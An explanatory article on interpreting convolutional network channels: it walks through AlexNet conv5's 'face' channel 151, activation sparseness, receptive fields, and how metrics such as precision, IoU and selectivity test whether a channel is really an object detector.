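# Sparse, localised channel activations in convolutional networks: how to tell what a channel detects from a few images

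## Channels, activation maps and the channel that lit up on faces

A convolutional neural network is a program, used mostly on images, that works in a series of steps called layers. Each layer turns one block of numbers into another, and the last layer outputs a score for each label the program can give. Researchers can see what a middle layer computes by drawing its numbers as small grey maps, bright where a number is large and black where it is zero. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues did this for live webcam video in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015). They drew one layer as a grid of 256 maps, most of which are largely dark. When a face comes into view, one of the maps shows a bright patch where the face is.

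Yosinski and colleagues call this part of the network a face detector, and they may well be right. But a detector of skin, or of a pair of eyes, would light up in the same place on the same face, so the patch alone can't show which of these it is. To work out what evidence would, we need to know where the patch comes from.

### From filter to activation map

A computer stores a colour image as a grid of pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. A filter is a block of numbers, called weights, that fits over a small window of that grid. In the Stanford computer vision lecture *Image Classification with CNNs*, Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025) use a window of 5 × 5 pixels, which with three colours makes 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 weights. The network multiplies each weight by the pixel value under it, adds up the products and a number called the bias, and records the result. It then moves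 the window along and repeats the calculation with the same weights. On an image 32 pixels square, the window fits in 28 positions across and 28 down (32 − 5 + 1 = 28), so the filter produces a 28 × 28 grid of results.

That grid is the filter's activation map for the image. A channel is one such filter, applied at every position. A layer with six filters has six channels and produces six maps, which it stacks into a block 28 wide, 28 high and 6 deep. The next layer takes this block as input, as the first layer took the image, and each of its filters has weights for all six maps. A training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them over many labelled images until the network's final scores match the labels as often as possible. It never assigns the channels in the middle layers particular things to detect.

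Much of the display is black because each convolutional layer is followed by a rectifier, or ReLU (for "rectified linear unit"), which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The formula is f(x) = max(0, x). MIT's lecture slides give a small example in which the "image" is a single row of ten pixels, 0 0 1 1 1 0 1 0 0 0, and the filter has three weights, −1, 1 and −1. Sliding the filter along the row gives −1, 0, −1, 0, −2, 1, −1, 0. The rectifier turns this into 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. Seven of the eight values are now zero, and the remaining 1 marks where the row has a single 1 with a 0 on either side.

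In this toy case, we can prove what the channel detects without a test image. If every pixel is 0 or 1, the sum −a + b − c is positive only when b is 1 and both its neighbours are 0. So the channel responds only to isolated bright pixels.

Such a proof is not possible for the layer with the face patch. Yosinski and colleagues used a near copy of AlexNet, the network Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton built in 2012 and described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. AlexNet has five convolutional layers, followed by three "fully connected" ones in which every unit receives every value from the layer before. It has about 60 million trained parameters, nearly all of them weights, and outputs scores for 1,000 labels. The fifth convolutional layer, conv5, has 256 filters. Each filter covers a window of 3 × 3 positions in 192 maps of the layer below, so it has 1,728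 weights. These weights apply to the fourth layer's maps, not to pixels. A large weight on the 87th map is informative only to someone who already knows what that map responds to, and finding that out is the same problem one layer down. Researchers therefore mostly study conv5 by showing the network images and observing how the channels respond.

They watch 256 maps of 13 × 13 values, or 43,264 numbers for each image. Each map keeps the layout of the image, so a bright value in the upper left of the map corresponds to something in the upper left of the image. But the map is much coarser than the image, with 13 values covering a width of 227 pixels. Each value depends on a whole region of the image around its position, called its receptive field.

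### Channel 151

Yosinski and his co-authors presented their work at a machine-learning workshop in Lille in 2015 and released the software as the Deep Visualization Toolbox. It shows how every channel of a chosen layer responds to a live webcam feed or a saved picture. The toolbox displays the conv5 maps in a 16 × 16 grid. Only positions within a map carry information, because the order of the maps in the grid is arbitrary.

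Clicking on a channel enlarges its map and shows further pictures. One uses a method that Zeiler and Fergus introduced in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). It keeps one activation, sets all the others in the layer to zero, and runs the network's operations backwards to the pixels, which gives a rough image of what in the scene produced that activation. The toolbox also shows synthetic images, optimised to excite the channel, and the nine patches from the training images on which the channel responded most strongly. The live maps appear at once, but the synthetic images and top nine patches are too slow to compute while the user waits. According to the software's documentation, as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *DeepVis Toolbox* page, finding the top nine patches for all units takes 40 hours over 1.3 million training images.

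The channel with the bright patch is number 151 of conv5. Its top nine images all show human faces, but it also lit up on the face of a cat in front of the webcam and on a lion's face in a photograph that Yosinski and colleagues loaded. They therefore describe it as a channel for human and animal faces. Someone who had seen only the top nine images would probably have left out the animals.

The finding was surprising because nobody had trained the network to find faces. Its training images came from the ImageNet challenge, whose 1,000 labels include "husky", "barber chair" and "volleyball" but not "face". Only three of the labels, "scuba diver", "bridegroom" and "baseball player", name kinds of people. Many of the images do contain faces, however. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) marked the human faces in all 1,431,093 images of the challenge and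 found that 243,198 of them (17%) contained at least one. Faces are much more common under some labels than others, appearing in 59% of the images of clothing and 48% of those of musical instruments, but in under 2% of the images of birds. A face in an image is therefore evidence about which label is right.

This fits Yosinski and colleagues' explanation that the network learns to detect faces because they are useful partial information for a later decision. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, and a result from Yang and colleagues suggests that the gain from human faces is small. Yang and colleagues trained a range of networks, including AlexNet, on a version of the data with the faces blurred. Top-5 accuracy (how often the correct label is among the network's five best guesses) fell by only 0.4 percentage points on average. The explanation could still be right, because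 a network that never sees a clear face can learn to rely on hats and shoulders instead. Yang and colleagues also set out to blur only human faces, while channel 151 responds to cats and lions as well.

Yosinski and colleagues also claim that the channel keeps responding to a face when its scale, pose, lighting or surroundings change. This is the main reason to call the channel a detector. They contrast the channel with the network's last three layers, where camera noise alone noticeably changed the values.

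They established the robustness by eye. A user moves about in front of the webcam, or loads a still picture, and sees whether the patch stays. This is better evidence than a single photograph, because if the patch follows a head across the room while the wall behind it stays still, the wall is not the cause. The user can also cover the face with a hand and see whether the patch disappears. But skin, hair and eyes all move with the head, so moving about can't show whether the channel responds to one of them or to the whole face.

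Yosinski and colleagues also do not report how many faces they tried, how bright a patch had to be to count as a response, or how often the channel missed a face or responded to a scene without one. They offer the tool as a way of building intuition, and it is a good one. But *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a survey of the field, says a major limitation of visualisation methods generally is that their interpretation is subjective and usually rests on visual inspection by the people who devised the method.

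Yang and colleagues did count errors made by Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service they used for a first pass at finding human faces. They chose categories in which they expected it to do badly. It reported 32 faces that were not human in 50 images of gorillas, and 12 in 50 images of Irish setters. Testing chosen categories in this way can show that a face detector is badly wrong on a particular kind of image. The 2015 paper has no such figures for channel 151, and a response to a gorilla might not be an error for a channel that is supposed to respond to animal faces.

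### Channel 2 and the flowers on the blanket

In the same study, channel 2 of conv5 responded to flowers as well as dog faces. Dog faces produce its strongest responses, so anyone who saw only its top nine images would call it a dog-face detector. But in the webcam scene with the cat, the channel also responded to the flowers on a blanket, at the bottom of the picture and halfway up the right side.

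Yosinski and colleagues point out that the top nine images would never have revealed the channel's response to flowers, since they contain no flowers. The synthetic images show this response in part. The top nine correctly show that the channel responds more strongly to dog faces than to anything else in the training set, but they don't show what it responds to less strongly. Nothing in the paper suggests that anyone put the blanket there as a test, so the discovery looks like luck. If the blanket had been plain, channel 2 would have been recorded as detecting only dog faces.

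The top nine images for channel 151 were also incomplete, though less seriously, because they left out the cat and the lion. Including those two only widens the description from "human faces" to "faces", whereas no convenient word covers both flowers and dogs. The published observations can't rule out that channel 151 also responds to some unrelated kind of image that nobody happened to hold up to the webcam.

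The cat picture also illustrates that a single image does little to show what a channel detects. Channel 151 and a third channel, number 111, both respond strongly to the cat's face, so from this picture alone they could be detecting the same thing. However, the top nine images for channel 111 are all cats, and its synthetic images show catlike fur and ears, while the top nine for channel 151 are all people.

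Yosinski and colleagues concluded more generally from cases like these that the later convolutional layers have channels for specific things such as text, fruit, wheels and faces, whereas one might have expected each thing to show up only as a pattern spread over many channels. But in their discussion they call the channels "somewhat local", add that not all of them correspond to natural parts, and leave open whether the network divides up the world as people do.

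Asking whether channel 151 is a face detector raises three separate questions, and answering one does not answer the others. The first is what a bright patch in the 13 × 13 activation map indicates about the location and extent of whatever caused it, and what the dark areas indicate. The second is what "detects" means. A channel might respond to every face but also to many other things, or only to faces but not to all of them, and someone has to decide whether a lion's face counts. The third is what we can conclude about untested images from those tested so far, which here are nine photographs, a cat, some lions and whoever was sitting at the webcam.

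## What a sparse, localised activation map shows

When a face comes into view, only a few of the 169 cells in channel 151's map turn bright, where a cell is one position holding one value. Any sum of zero or less appears black, so −0.1 looks the same as −50. A black cell's part of the picture may therefore still contain something like a face, and the network may still respond to that part through the 255 other channels that cover it.

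### Why most of the map is black

The zeros come from the rectifier. Some networks instead use tanh, a smooth function, and *Hardware Efficient Approximate Convolution with Tunable Error Tolerance for CNNs* (2026) points out that tanh leaves no zeros in the maps.

But the rectifier alone would set only about half the values to zero. In a network with random weights, positive and negative sums are about equally common, and *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022) reports that around 50% of outputs are non-zero. Training lowers that share considerably. The paper is mainly about transformers, the type of network behind most language models, but it also reports a weaker form of the effect in ResNet, a convolutional network.

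*Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) reports the share of non-zero values in AlexNet's convolutional layers on ImageNet's validation images. The share is about 49% in the first layer, drops to 19% in the second, rises to 31% in the third and fourth, and falls to 10% in conv5.

The figure for conv5 is probably low because its filters need combinations of inputs that seldom occur together. For example, if a filter adds up three inputs, each 0 or 1, and has a bias of −2, its sum is positive only when all three inputs are 1. If each input is 1 at 30% of positions, independently of the others, this happens at 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of positions. Real inputs aren't independent, since features such as eyes and noses tend to appear together, so the real figure would be higher, but still below 30%.

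*Compressing DMA Engine* (2017), a paper on saving memory during training, offers a similar hypothesis, that late layers respond to features of particular classes and so stay at zero for images of other classes. It also found that the share of non-zero values in AlexNet drops sharply when training begins and then rises again.

### Sparse across positions, images or channels

Ten per cent of conv5's 43,264 values is roughly 4,300 non-zero values per image. That average doesn't show how the values are distributed across the 256 maps. They could fill about 25 maps and leave the rest black, or there could be 16 or 17 in every map.

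It matters which of three kinds of sparseness someone means. A map is sparse across positions if few of its cells are active. A channel is sparse across images if few images activate it, which neuroscientists call lifetime sparseness. A layer is sparse across channels if a given image activates few of its channels, which neuroscientists call population sparseness.

One formula can measure all three. It comes from Treves and Rolls, who, as *The Role of Architectural and Learning Constraints in Neural Network Models* explains, derived it from an analysis of the capacity of neural networks:

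a = (mean of r)² / (mean of r²)

Here r is the response, and the means run over cells, images or channels, depending on the question. Suppose 9 of the 169 cells in a map have the value v and the rest are zero. The mean is 9v/169 and the mean of the squares is 9v²/169. Squaring the first and dividing by the second gives 9/169, or about 0.053. Because v cancels, the ratio doesn't depend on how strong the activation is. With a single active cell the ratio would be 1/169, or about 0.006, and with all cells equal it would be 1.

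When the active cells have unequal values, the ratio no longer equals the fraction of cells that are active. If one of the nine cells has the value 10 and the other eight have the value 1, the ratio falls to 0.018, the same as for three equal cells. The ratio also doesn't depend on where the cells are. Nine equal cells scattered over the map give 0.053, the same as a 3 × 3 block, so a low value doesn't show that the response is spatially localised. Papers also differ in whether a low or a high value means sparse. *Emergence of sparse coding, balance and decorrelation*, which models the visual cortex, subtracts the ratio from 1, so high values mean sparse.

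None of the three kinds of sparseness implies another, as three made-up layers of 256 channels show. The table gives the ratio for each, using a channel's mean value as its response to an image. It leaves out maps and channels that are entirely black, because their ratio would be 0/0.

| Made-up layer | Across positions | Across images | Across channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every channel lights one cell in every image | 0.006 | 1 | 1 |
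| All channels light their whole maps on the same 1 image in 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| One channel lights its whole map on every image, and the others never respond | 1 | 1 | 0.004 |

Real layers are less extreme, but they can also be sparse in one sense and not in another. *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development* notes that lifetime and population sparseness are surprisingly poorly correlated for some ways of coding images.

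The face patch on channel 151 shows sparseness across positions in one image. Measuring sparseness across images takes many of them, and a ranked activation curve is a convenient way to show the result. Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, studied VGG-M, a network with five convolutional layers, using 1.2 million ImageNet images. For each channel, they sorted the images from the strongest response to the weakest, and they plotted the top 400 responses for a selection of channels in each layer. Some curves stay high, meaning that hundreds of images activate the channel almost as strongly as the top image does. Others drop steeply after the first few images.

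The plot can't support Rafegas and colleagues' description of the channels with high curves as responding to almost all images, because 400 images are only about 0.03% of the dataset. ImageNet has far more than 400 images with faces, so a channel that responded equally to every face would also have a flat curve. The selection also includes the most extreme channels in each layer, and typical ones may differ less. Yosinski and colleagues mention, from then-unpublished work, that most channels' activations have similarly shaped distributions and differ mainly in scale.

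In *Hierarchical Sparse Coding of Objects in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Liu, Zhen and Liu (2020) measured sparseness across channels in AlexNet. For each category, they averaged each channel's map and then its values over the 50 validation images, and computed an index from 0 (all channels respond equally) to 1 (only one responds). The median over the 1,000 categories was below 0.4 in every layer. It tended to rise through the convolutional layers, with the largest increase at conv5.

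We would get an index of 0.4 if about 60% of the channels responded equally and the rest not at all. This is compatible with only 10% of the layer's values being non-zero, because the index uses each channel's average response to a category, while the 10% counts individual values. One non-zero cell is enough to make a map's average non-zero, and a channel needs to respond to only a few of a category's images to have a non-zero average for the category. Liu and colleagues also rescaled the responses before computing the index, which turns most zeros into positive numbers.

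In their experiments, shuffling the learned biases within each layer while leaving the weights alone stopped sparseness from rising towards the later layers. Shuffling the weights or removing the rectifiers made it fall instead. So the sparseness of the late layers depends on the learned weights and biases as well as on the rectifier.

### How much of the picture one cell depends on

A bright cell looks like a small spot on the picture, but its receptive field is much larger. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a formula for the field's width:

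r = 1 + Σ (k − 1) × (product of the strides of all earlier layers)

The sum runs over the layers, k is the width of a layer's window, and the stride is how far the window moves each time. The product of the earlier layers' strides is the step, the distance in image pixels between neighbouring cells of the layer's input map. AlexNet also has pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each window and also widen the receptive field.

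| Layer | Window | Stride | Added width | Receptive field | Step between cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 11 | 4 | 10 × 1 = 10 | 11 | 4 |
| pool1 | 3 | 2 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 19 | 8 |
| conv2 | 5 | 1 | 4 × 8 = 32 | 51 | 8 |
| pool2 | 3 | 2 | 2 × 8 = 16 | 67 | 16 |
| conv3 | 3 | 1 | 2 × 16 = 32 | 99 | 16 |
| conv4 | 3 | 1 | 2 × 16 = 32 | 131 | 16 |
| conv5 | 3 | 1 | 2 × 16 = 32 | 163 | 16 |

The results agree with the sizes that *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) lists for the same architecture: 19 pixels for pool1, 67 for pool2, 99 for conv3 and 131 for conv4. Including the pooling layer after conv5 gives 195 pixels, which matches both papers.

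A conv5 cell therefore depends on a square 163 pixels wide in an image 227 pixels wide. For a cell near the middle, that square covers about half the image's area. If a face takes up a third of the image's width, or 76 pixels, the cell's receptive field also contains the hair, the neck and much of the wall behind. Any of these could contribute to the bright value.

The receptive fields of neighbouring cells share 147 of their 163 columns. If the bright cell is centred on that 76-pixel face, a cell two places to the side still has the whole face in its field but may be black. In that case, the activation depends on where the face is within the field.

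Pixels near the centre usually matter most. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, explain this by counting paths. A central pixel can affect the cell through many more paths than a pixel at the edge. In the simplest case they analyse, every filter is two pixels wide, all weights are 1 and there are no rectifiers. With four such layers, five pixels in a row affect the output, through 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 paths respectively. As layers are added, this pattern approaches a bell curve whose width grows with the square root of the number of layers, whereas the full receptive field grows in proportion to the number of layers. Luo and colleagues call the region with a non-negligible influence the effective receptive field.

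Their theory assumes random or uniform weights, and they note that the effective field can grow during training, so for a trained AlexNet it is better to measure the field. Zhou and colleagues took the images that most strongly activated each channel, covered a patch 11 pixels square at about 5,000 positions in each image, recorded how much the activation changed each time, and averaged the results. In the network trained on ImageNet, the measured field was about 60 pixels wide in conv4, compared with a theoretical 131. After the last pooling layer it was about 70, compared with 195.

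They list no figure for conv5, but it presumably lies between the two. That would make the effective field about 40% as wide as the theoretical one, or a sixth of its area. The far wall would then be a less likely cause of a bright cell. But a region 65 pixels wide can still hold most of our 76-pixel face, including the eyes, nose and mouth, so we still can't tell which of them the channel depends on. The figures are also averages, and the size varies a lot between channels.

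### Why the patch follows a moving face

In the webcam demonstration, the patch moves across the map as the person moves across the room. Convolution would produce this movement whether the channel detected the whole face or only a local feature inside it, so the movement alone does not show that the channel is tracking the face.

This is because a channel applies the same weights at every position. If the whole picture shifts 16 pixels to the right, each conv5 cell receives what its left-hand neighbour received before, so away from the edges the map shifts by exactly one cell. This is called translation equivariance. The row of ten pixels used earlier to explain the rectifier, 0 0 1 1 1 0 1 0 0 0, gave a response in the sixth place. Moving the row one pixel to the right, to 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 1 0 0, moves the response to the seventh. An untrained filter with random weights would do the same.

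So the patch would follow the head just as well if channel 151 responded only to an eye.

The match is only approximate for shifts that aren't multiples of 16 pixels, because the pooling windows and the first layer's filters then cover the face slightly differently. A patch may brighten or dim when someone moves a little, even though the channel still responds to the same thing.

Convolution alone does not preserve a channel's response to a face when its size, angle or lighting changes. If the patch persists through those changes, as Yosinski and colleagues report, the rest of the network's design and training must account for it. This is better evidence that the channel detects faces than the patch moving with the face, although a channel that detects eyes could tolerate the same changes.

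### What the display can add

The scale used to turn activations into shades of grey affects what a viewer notices. If software makes the largest value in each map white, a map that peaks at 0.5 looks as bright as one that peaks at 50, and a viewer can mistake a very weak response for a strong one. With one scale for the whole layer, the weak map would look black, and a viewer might conclude that the channel had not responded. Yosinski and colleagues describe the maps as greyscale images but don't state the scale.

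Average activation can differ greatly between channels. In the first layer, Yosinski and colleagues found that the five edge filters for the coarsest patterns had an average activation of 90, while the five for the finest patterns had an average of 5.4. In the higher layers, most channels had similar averages, with a few unusually high or low. Comparing two channels therefore requires the activation values as well as the pictures.

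Enlarging a small map, such as one of 13 × 13 values, to fill a panel on the screen can also mislead. If the software blends neighbouring values, a single bright cell becomes a round blob, and two bright cells, one above the other, become an upright oval. On a portrait, that oval can look like the outline of a head, though the network computed only two numbers there. Drawing each value as a hard-edged square avoids this.

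A map stretched over the photograph is also slightly misaligned. The centres of the receptive fields are 16 pixels apart, but stretching 13 cells over 227 pixels puts the cell centres 17.5 pixels apart. The two sets of centres line up in the middle of the photograph and differ by about 9 pixels at the edges.

Padding can also distort the activations near the edges of a map. Before each convolutional layer from the second on, AlexNet surrounds the maps with zeros so that the filters can also be applied at the border. By Araujo and colleagues' formula, this padding is equivalent to 64 pixels on each side of the image. Only the 25 cells in the middle of a conv5 map have receptive fields entirely inside the image, and 63% of a corner cell's field lies outside the image. A face at the edge can therefore produce a different response from the same face in the middle, and a bright or dark rim around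 a map may have nothing to do with the scene. Because the centre of a receptive field affects the response most, the effect of padding is probably serious only in the outermost ring of cells, but that ring contains 48 of the map's 169 cells.

### Localised maps and localist codes

Yosinski and colleagues call the channels "somewhat local", meaning that single channels seem to stand for single things, which is called a localist code. The term does not refer to the small bright patches. In the alternative, a distributed code, each channel takes part in the patterns for many things.

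A spatially localised patch is not evidence of a localist code. For example, a layer with three channels could represent a face by activating A and B, a dog by activating B and C, and a flower by activating A and C. This code is distributed because no channel stands for any one of the three. Yet a photograph of a face would produce a bright patch at the face's location in both A and B, with black everywhere else. Someone who saw only the maps for that photograph could call A a face detector, and would need another picture to learn that it also responds to flowers. Channel 2 of conv5, which responds to dogs and flowers, seems to be a real example.

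A channel that detects only one thing may also produce a map that isn't sparse or localised. For example, a channel that responded only to grass could be active across its whole map on a photograph of a lawn.

Evidence about the code has to come from comparisons across images and channels. Liu and colleagues' index makes such comparisons, and its values suggest a code between localist and distributed, with conv5 closer to localist than most of the earlier layers. Rafegas and colleagues compare the labels of the 100 images that most strongly activate each channel. They speculate that a channel whose images come from very few classes may belong to a localist code, and one whose images come from many classes to a distributed code.

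## What it means to say that a channel detects faces

People who call channel 151 a face detector usually mean that it responds to most faces and to little else. These are separate claims, because a channel that is active on every image responds to every face but also to everything else. They could also mean only that the channel sometimes responds to faces, and one bright patch on one face is enough to establish that.

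The strongest claim is that every face activates the channel more than any image without a face does, so that a single threshold on its activation would separate faces from everything else without error. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, call such a unit localist. *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (2018) describes units like this, whose activation alone is enough to tell whether an input belongs to a class.

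### Hits, false alarms and precision

To put numbers on these claims, we first need to decide when a channel counts as active on an image. One common rule is that the largest value in its map must exceed a threshold. Suppose we apply this rule to 10,000 images, 500 of which show a face, and get these (invented) counts:

| | Channel active | Channel not active | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 450 | 50 | 500 |
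| No face | 285 | 9,215 | 9,500 |
| Total | 735 | 9,265 | 10,000 |

The hit rate is the share of face images on which the channel is active, 450/500 = 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of images without a face on which it is active, 285/9,500 = 3%. Precision is the share of the active images that show a face, 450/735 = 61%.

Two further measures combine these counts. Informedness is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, here 0.90 − 0.03 = 0.87. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for a channel that is active equally often with and without a face. Intersection over union (IoU), or overlap for short, is the number of images that both show a face and activate the channel, divided by the number that do either or both. Here it is 450/(450 + 50 + 285) = 0.57.

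Although this channel's false-alarm rate is only 3%, 39% of the images that activate it have no face in them, because images without faces outnumber images with faces by 19 to 1. If half of the 10,000 images showed faces, the same hit and false-alarm rates would give 4,500 hits and 150 false alarms, and precision would be 97%. If only 50 images showed faces, precision would be 13%. A precision figure therefore means little unless we know how common faces are in the probing dataset.

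All of these figures also depend on the threshold. Raising it removes false alarms but loses hits. For a localist channel, some threshold gives a hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of zero.

Someone who looked only at our invented channel's strongest responses might not notice its errors. The channel is active on 450 faces, so its top 60 images could easily all be faces, giving a precision of 100%. The 285 false alarms and the 50 missed faces would all be further down the ranking.

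### How researchers declared detectors

Zhou and colleagues reported object detectors in networks with AlexNet's design, using the top 60 images for each channel. They cut each image down to the region that activated the channel and showed all 60 to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site. The workers named a common theme, marked the images that did not fit it, and classified the theme on a scale from simple colours up to whole scenes. To catch careless answers, the researchers added three images with strongly negative scores, which workers had to mark as not fitting.

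A channel passed if more than 75% of its images fitted the theme, and about 60% of the channels in each layer passed. In the last pooling layer of a network trained to recognise scenes, Zhou and colleagues counted 15 channels for buildings, six for lamps and nine for people. Each of the nine responded to people at a particular scale or doing particular things. Such a channel can have a precision near 100% and still miss most of the people in a dataset, because the test doesn't measure the hit rate. The workers also chose the theme after seeing the images, so it was bound to fit them fairly well.

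Zhou and colleagues also used channels from the same layer to mark out objects in 8,220 scenes where every object already had a labelled outline, and they report that many of the channels did very well. This is better evidence than the top images, because nobody picked the scenes for the responses they produced.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, use labelled pixels instead of workers. Their dataset, Broden, has labels for over a thousand concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials and colours. For each channel, they find the value exceeded by only 0.5% of its activations across the dataset. They stretch each activation map to the size of the image, mark the pixels above that value, and compute the overlap between the marked pixels and those with a given label. This is the same formula as before, with pixels in place of images, so the channel has to respond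 in the right part of the right images. If the overlap exceeds 0.04, they call the channel a detector for that concept. If several concepts pass, they keep only the one with the highest score.

Suppose faces cover 0.5% of all pixels and the channel also marks 0.5%. If a share f of the marked pixels lies on faces, the overlap is f/(2 − f), which reaches the 0.04 threshold when f is about 0.077. So the channel could count as a face detector even if 92% of its marked pixels were not on faces. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) calls the threshold "surprisingly low" and notes that even the best examples in the 2017 paper reach an overlap of only about 30%.

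However, the 0.5% rule can also cause a low overlap. If faces covered 2% of the pixels, a channel whose marked pixels all lay on faces would score only 0.5/2 = 0.25.

An overlap of 0.04 is also well above chance. In the example where faces cover 0.5% of the pixels, marking pixels at random would give an overlap of about 0.0025. Bau and colleagues also replaced the 256 conv5 channels of a scene-trained AlexNet with 256 random mixtures of those channels. Together the mixtures carry the same information, but the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. So even the low threshold picks up something about single channels that mixtures mostly lack.

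Bau and colleagues defend their threshold by noting that other values change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. That is a good defence for comparing networks, which was their main purpose, but it doesn't justify calling a particular channel with an overlap of 0.05 a detector. Later papers still use the term for low overlaps. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) describes a channel with an overlap of 9.0% as a detector that locates airplanes, and *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) keeps 0.04 as the threshold for an interpretable detector.

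Human raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels for conv5 of the scene-trained AlexNet, compared with 91% of labels that people had written. The method can also find only concepts that Broden has a label for. If no label covers the faces of both people and animals, a channel that responds to both will get a poor score for a concept that is too narrow.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used average responses instead. They average each channel's map and then take the mean over all images of each class. Their class selectivity index compares the highest class mean, m₁, with the mean over all other classes, m₂:

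selectivity = (m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

The index is 0 if every class has the same mean and 1 if only one class activates the channel. With faces as the class, if our invented channel has an average value of 10 on active images and 0 on the rest, its mean is 9 for faces and 0.3 for other images, and the index is 8.7/9.3, or about 0.94. But a channel that was active on only 10% of faces and 0.33% of other images would have means of 1 and 0.033 and the same index. The index depends only on the ratio of the two means, so it can be high even if the channel misses nine faces out of ten.

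Morcos and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether selective channels matter to the network's output, which is a separate question from what the channels detect. They note that they measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as faces.

### Monarch butterflies and buses

Gale and colleagues applied these criteria to the same units and compared the results. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They recorded the responses of 233 of the 256 channels in conv5 and of 4,977 units in the first two fully connected layers, fc6 and fc7.

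For each unit, they calculated the class selectivity index and the largest share of the top 60 images that came from one class. They also calculated measures that account for misses and false alarms, including the hit rate at the lowest threshold that excludes every image from other classes, and maximum informedness, the highest informedness across all classes and thresholds.

The older measures made many units look like detectors. In fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 units had class selectivity above 0.9, and 14 had precision above 0.9. But no unit was localist, and the highest hit rate at a threshold with no false alarms was 8%, for an fc7 unit that favoured Monarch butterflies and had a precision of 0.97.

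Unit 1199 of fc6 shows how this can happen. Of its top 60 images, 59 are Monarch butterflies, so it easily passes the 75% test. But those 59 are only 5% of the 1,241 correctly classified Monarchs in the dataset. The remaining Monarchs are spread over the whole range of activations, and 72 of them produce no activation. The unit's informedness reaches its maximum of 0.82 at a lower threshold, but the great majority of the images above that threshold are not Monarchs.

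Gale and colleagues put that majority at over 99% and call it the false-alarm rate, but it is one minus precision. The figure needs some care, because they also give it for their best unit, which had an informedness of 0.91. With that informedness, the false-alarm rate in the usual sense can't be above 9%. By their own counts, one minus precision can then be at most about 98%, even if every Monarch were above the threshold.

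More importantly, the 99% figure is so high partly because Monarchs are rare, making up about one image in 580. If our invented channel, with its 90% hit rate and 3% false-alarm rate, detected an equally rare class, 95% of its active images would show something else. If the class made up 17% of the images, the share of ImageNet challenge images with a human face, only 14% of the channel's active images would show something else. The 5% and 8% hit rates at strict thresholds are therefore stronger evidence against the butterfly units than the 99% figure is.

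Gale and colleagues also tested channels that *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) had listed as bus detectors in two newer networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. Their test set had 100 images from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, three of which are kinds of bus. One VGG-16 channel with an overlap of 0.15 activated at least slightly on 99% of the bus images, but also on 49% of the others. Of its top 100 images, 53 were buses. In the version of GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the channel with the highest overlap for buses had no buses in its top 100 images.

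The VGG-16 channel clearly carries information about buses, but someone who used it to find buses would make many mistakes. Buses were 0.3% of the test images, so the 53 buses in the top 100 are about 177 times as many as chance would give. The 49% counts any activation above zero, however weak, and the mean activation was about ten times as high for buses as for other images.

Gale and colleagues also tested synthetic images like those in the Deep Visualization Toolbox, which researchers often use to decide what a unit detects. For each of 3,299 units, they showed five or six people a panel of 100 such images and asked whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. The answer was yes 71% of the time for units in AlexNet's output layer, which training assigns to particular classes, and 22% of the time for units in conv5.

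At least 80% of the viewers saw a common object in only 4% of the conv5 channels, about 11 of them. In those channels, the object they named matched the class of the channel's most active image only about a third of the time. For channel 183, viewers saw dogs and the most active image was a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest mean activation was "monitor".

Gale and colleagues conclude that networks of this kind do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers, but concede that how selective a detector must be is a matter of terminology. They suggest, as one reasonable standard, that a detector should have more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms at some threshold. Our invented channel meets this standard, with 450 hits, 50 misses and 285 false alarms. They don't report how many of their units would meet it.

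### Faces are not an output class

A good objection to applying this conclusion to channel 151 is that Gale and colleagues scored every unit against ImageNet's classes. These do not include "face", so a perfect face detector would have failed their test.

For example, a channel that was active on every image with a human face and on no others would be active on about 17% of ImageNet. If 90% of the images in its best-matching class showed a face, its hit rate for that class would be 90% and its false-alarm rate about 17%. Each class covers roughly one image in a thousand, so only about 0.5% of the images that activate the channel would belong to that class. By the measure used for the butterflies, over 99% of its responses would be false alarms, even though every image it responded to contained a face.

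ImageNet also gives each photograph only one label. If a bus appears in the background of a picture labelled "parking meter", a bus detector's response to it counts as a false alarm. This may make the scores for the bus channels too low, but correcting for it probably wouldn't show them to be good detectors.

Comparing the conv5 results with the earlier ones suggests that precision depends heavily on which labels are allowed. When workers could name any theme they liked, about 60% of the channels in each layer reached a precision of 75%. When Gale and colleagues allowed only output classes, the highest precision of any conv5 channel was 0.77, using a version of the measure based on the top 100 images. The two studies differ in other ways too, but part of the gap is probably due to channels that respond to things like faces, wheels and text, which are common in the images but have no output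 class.

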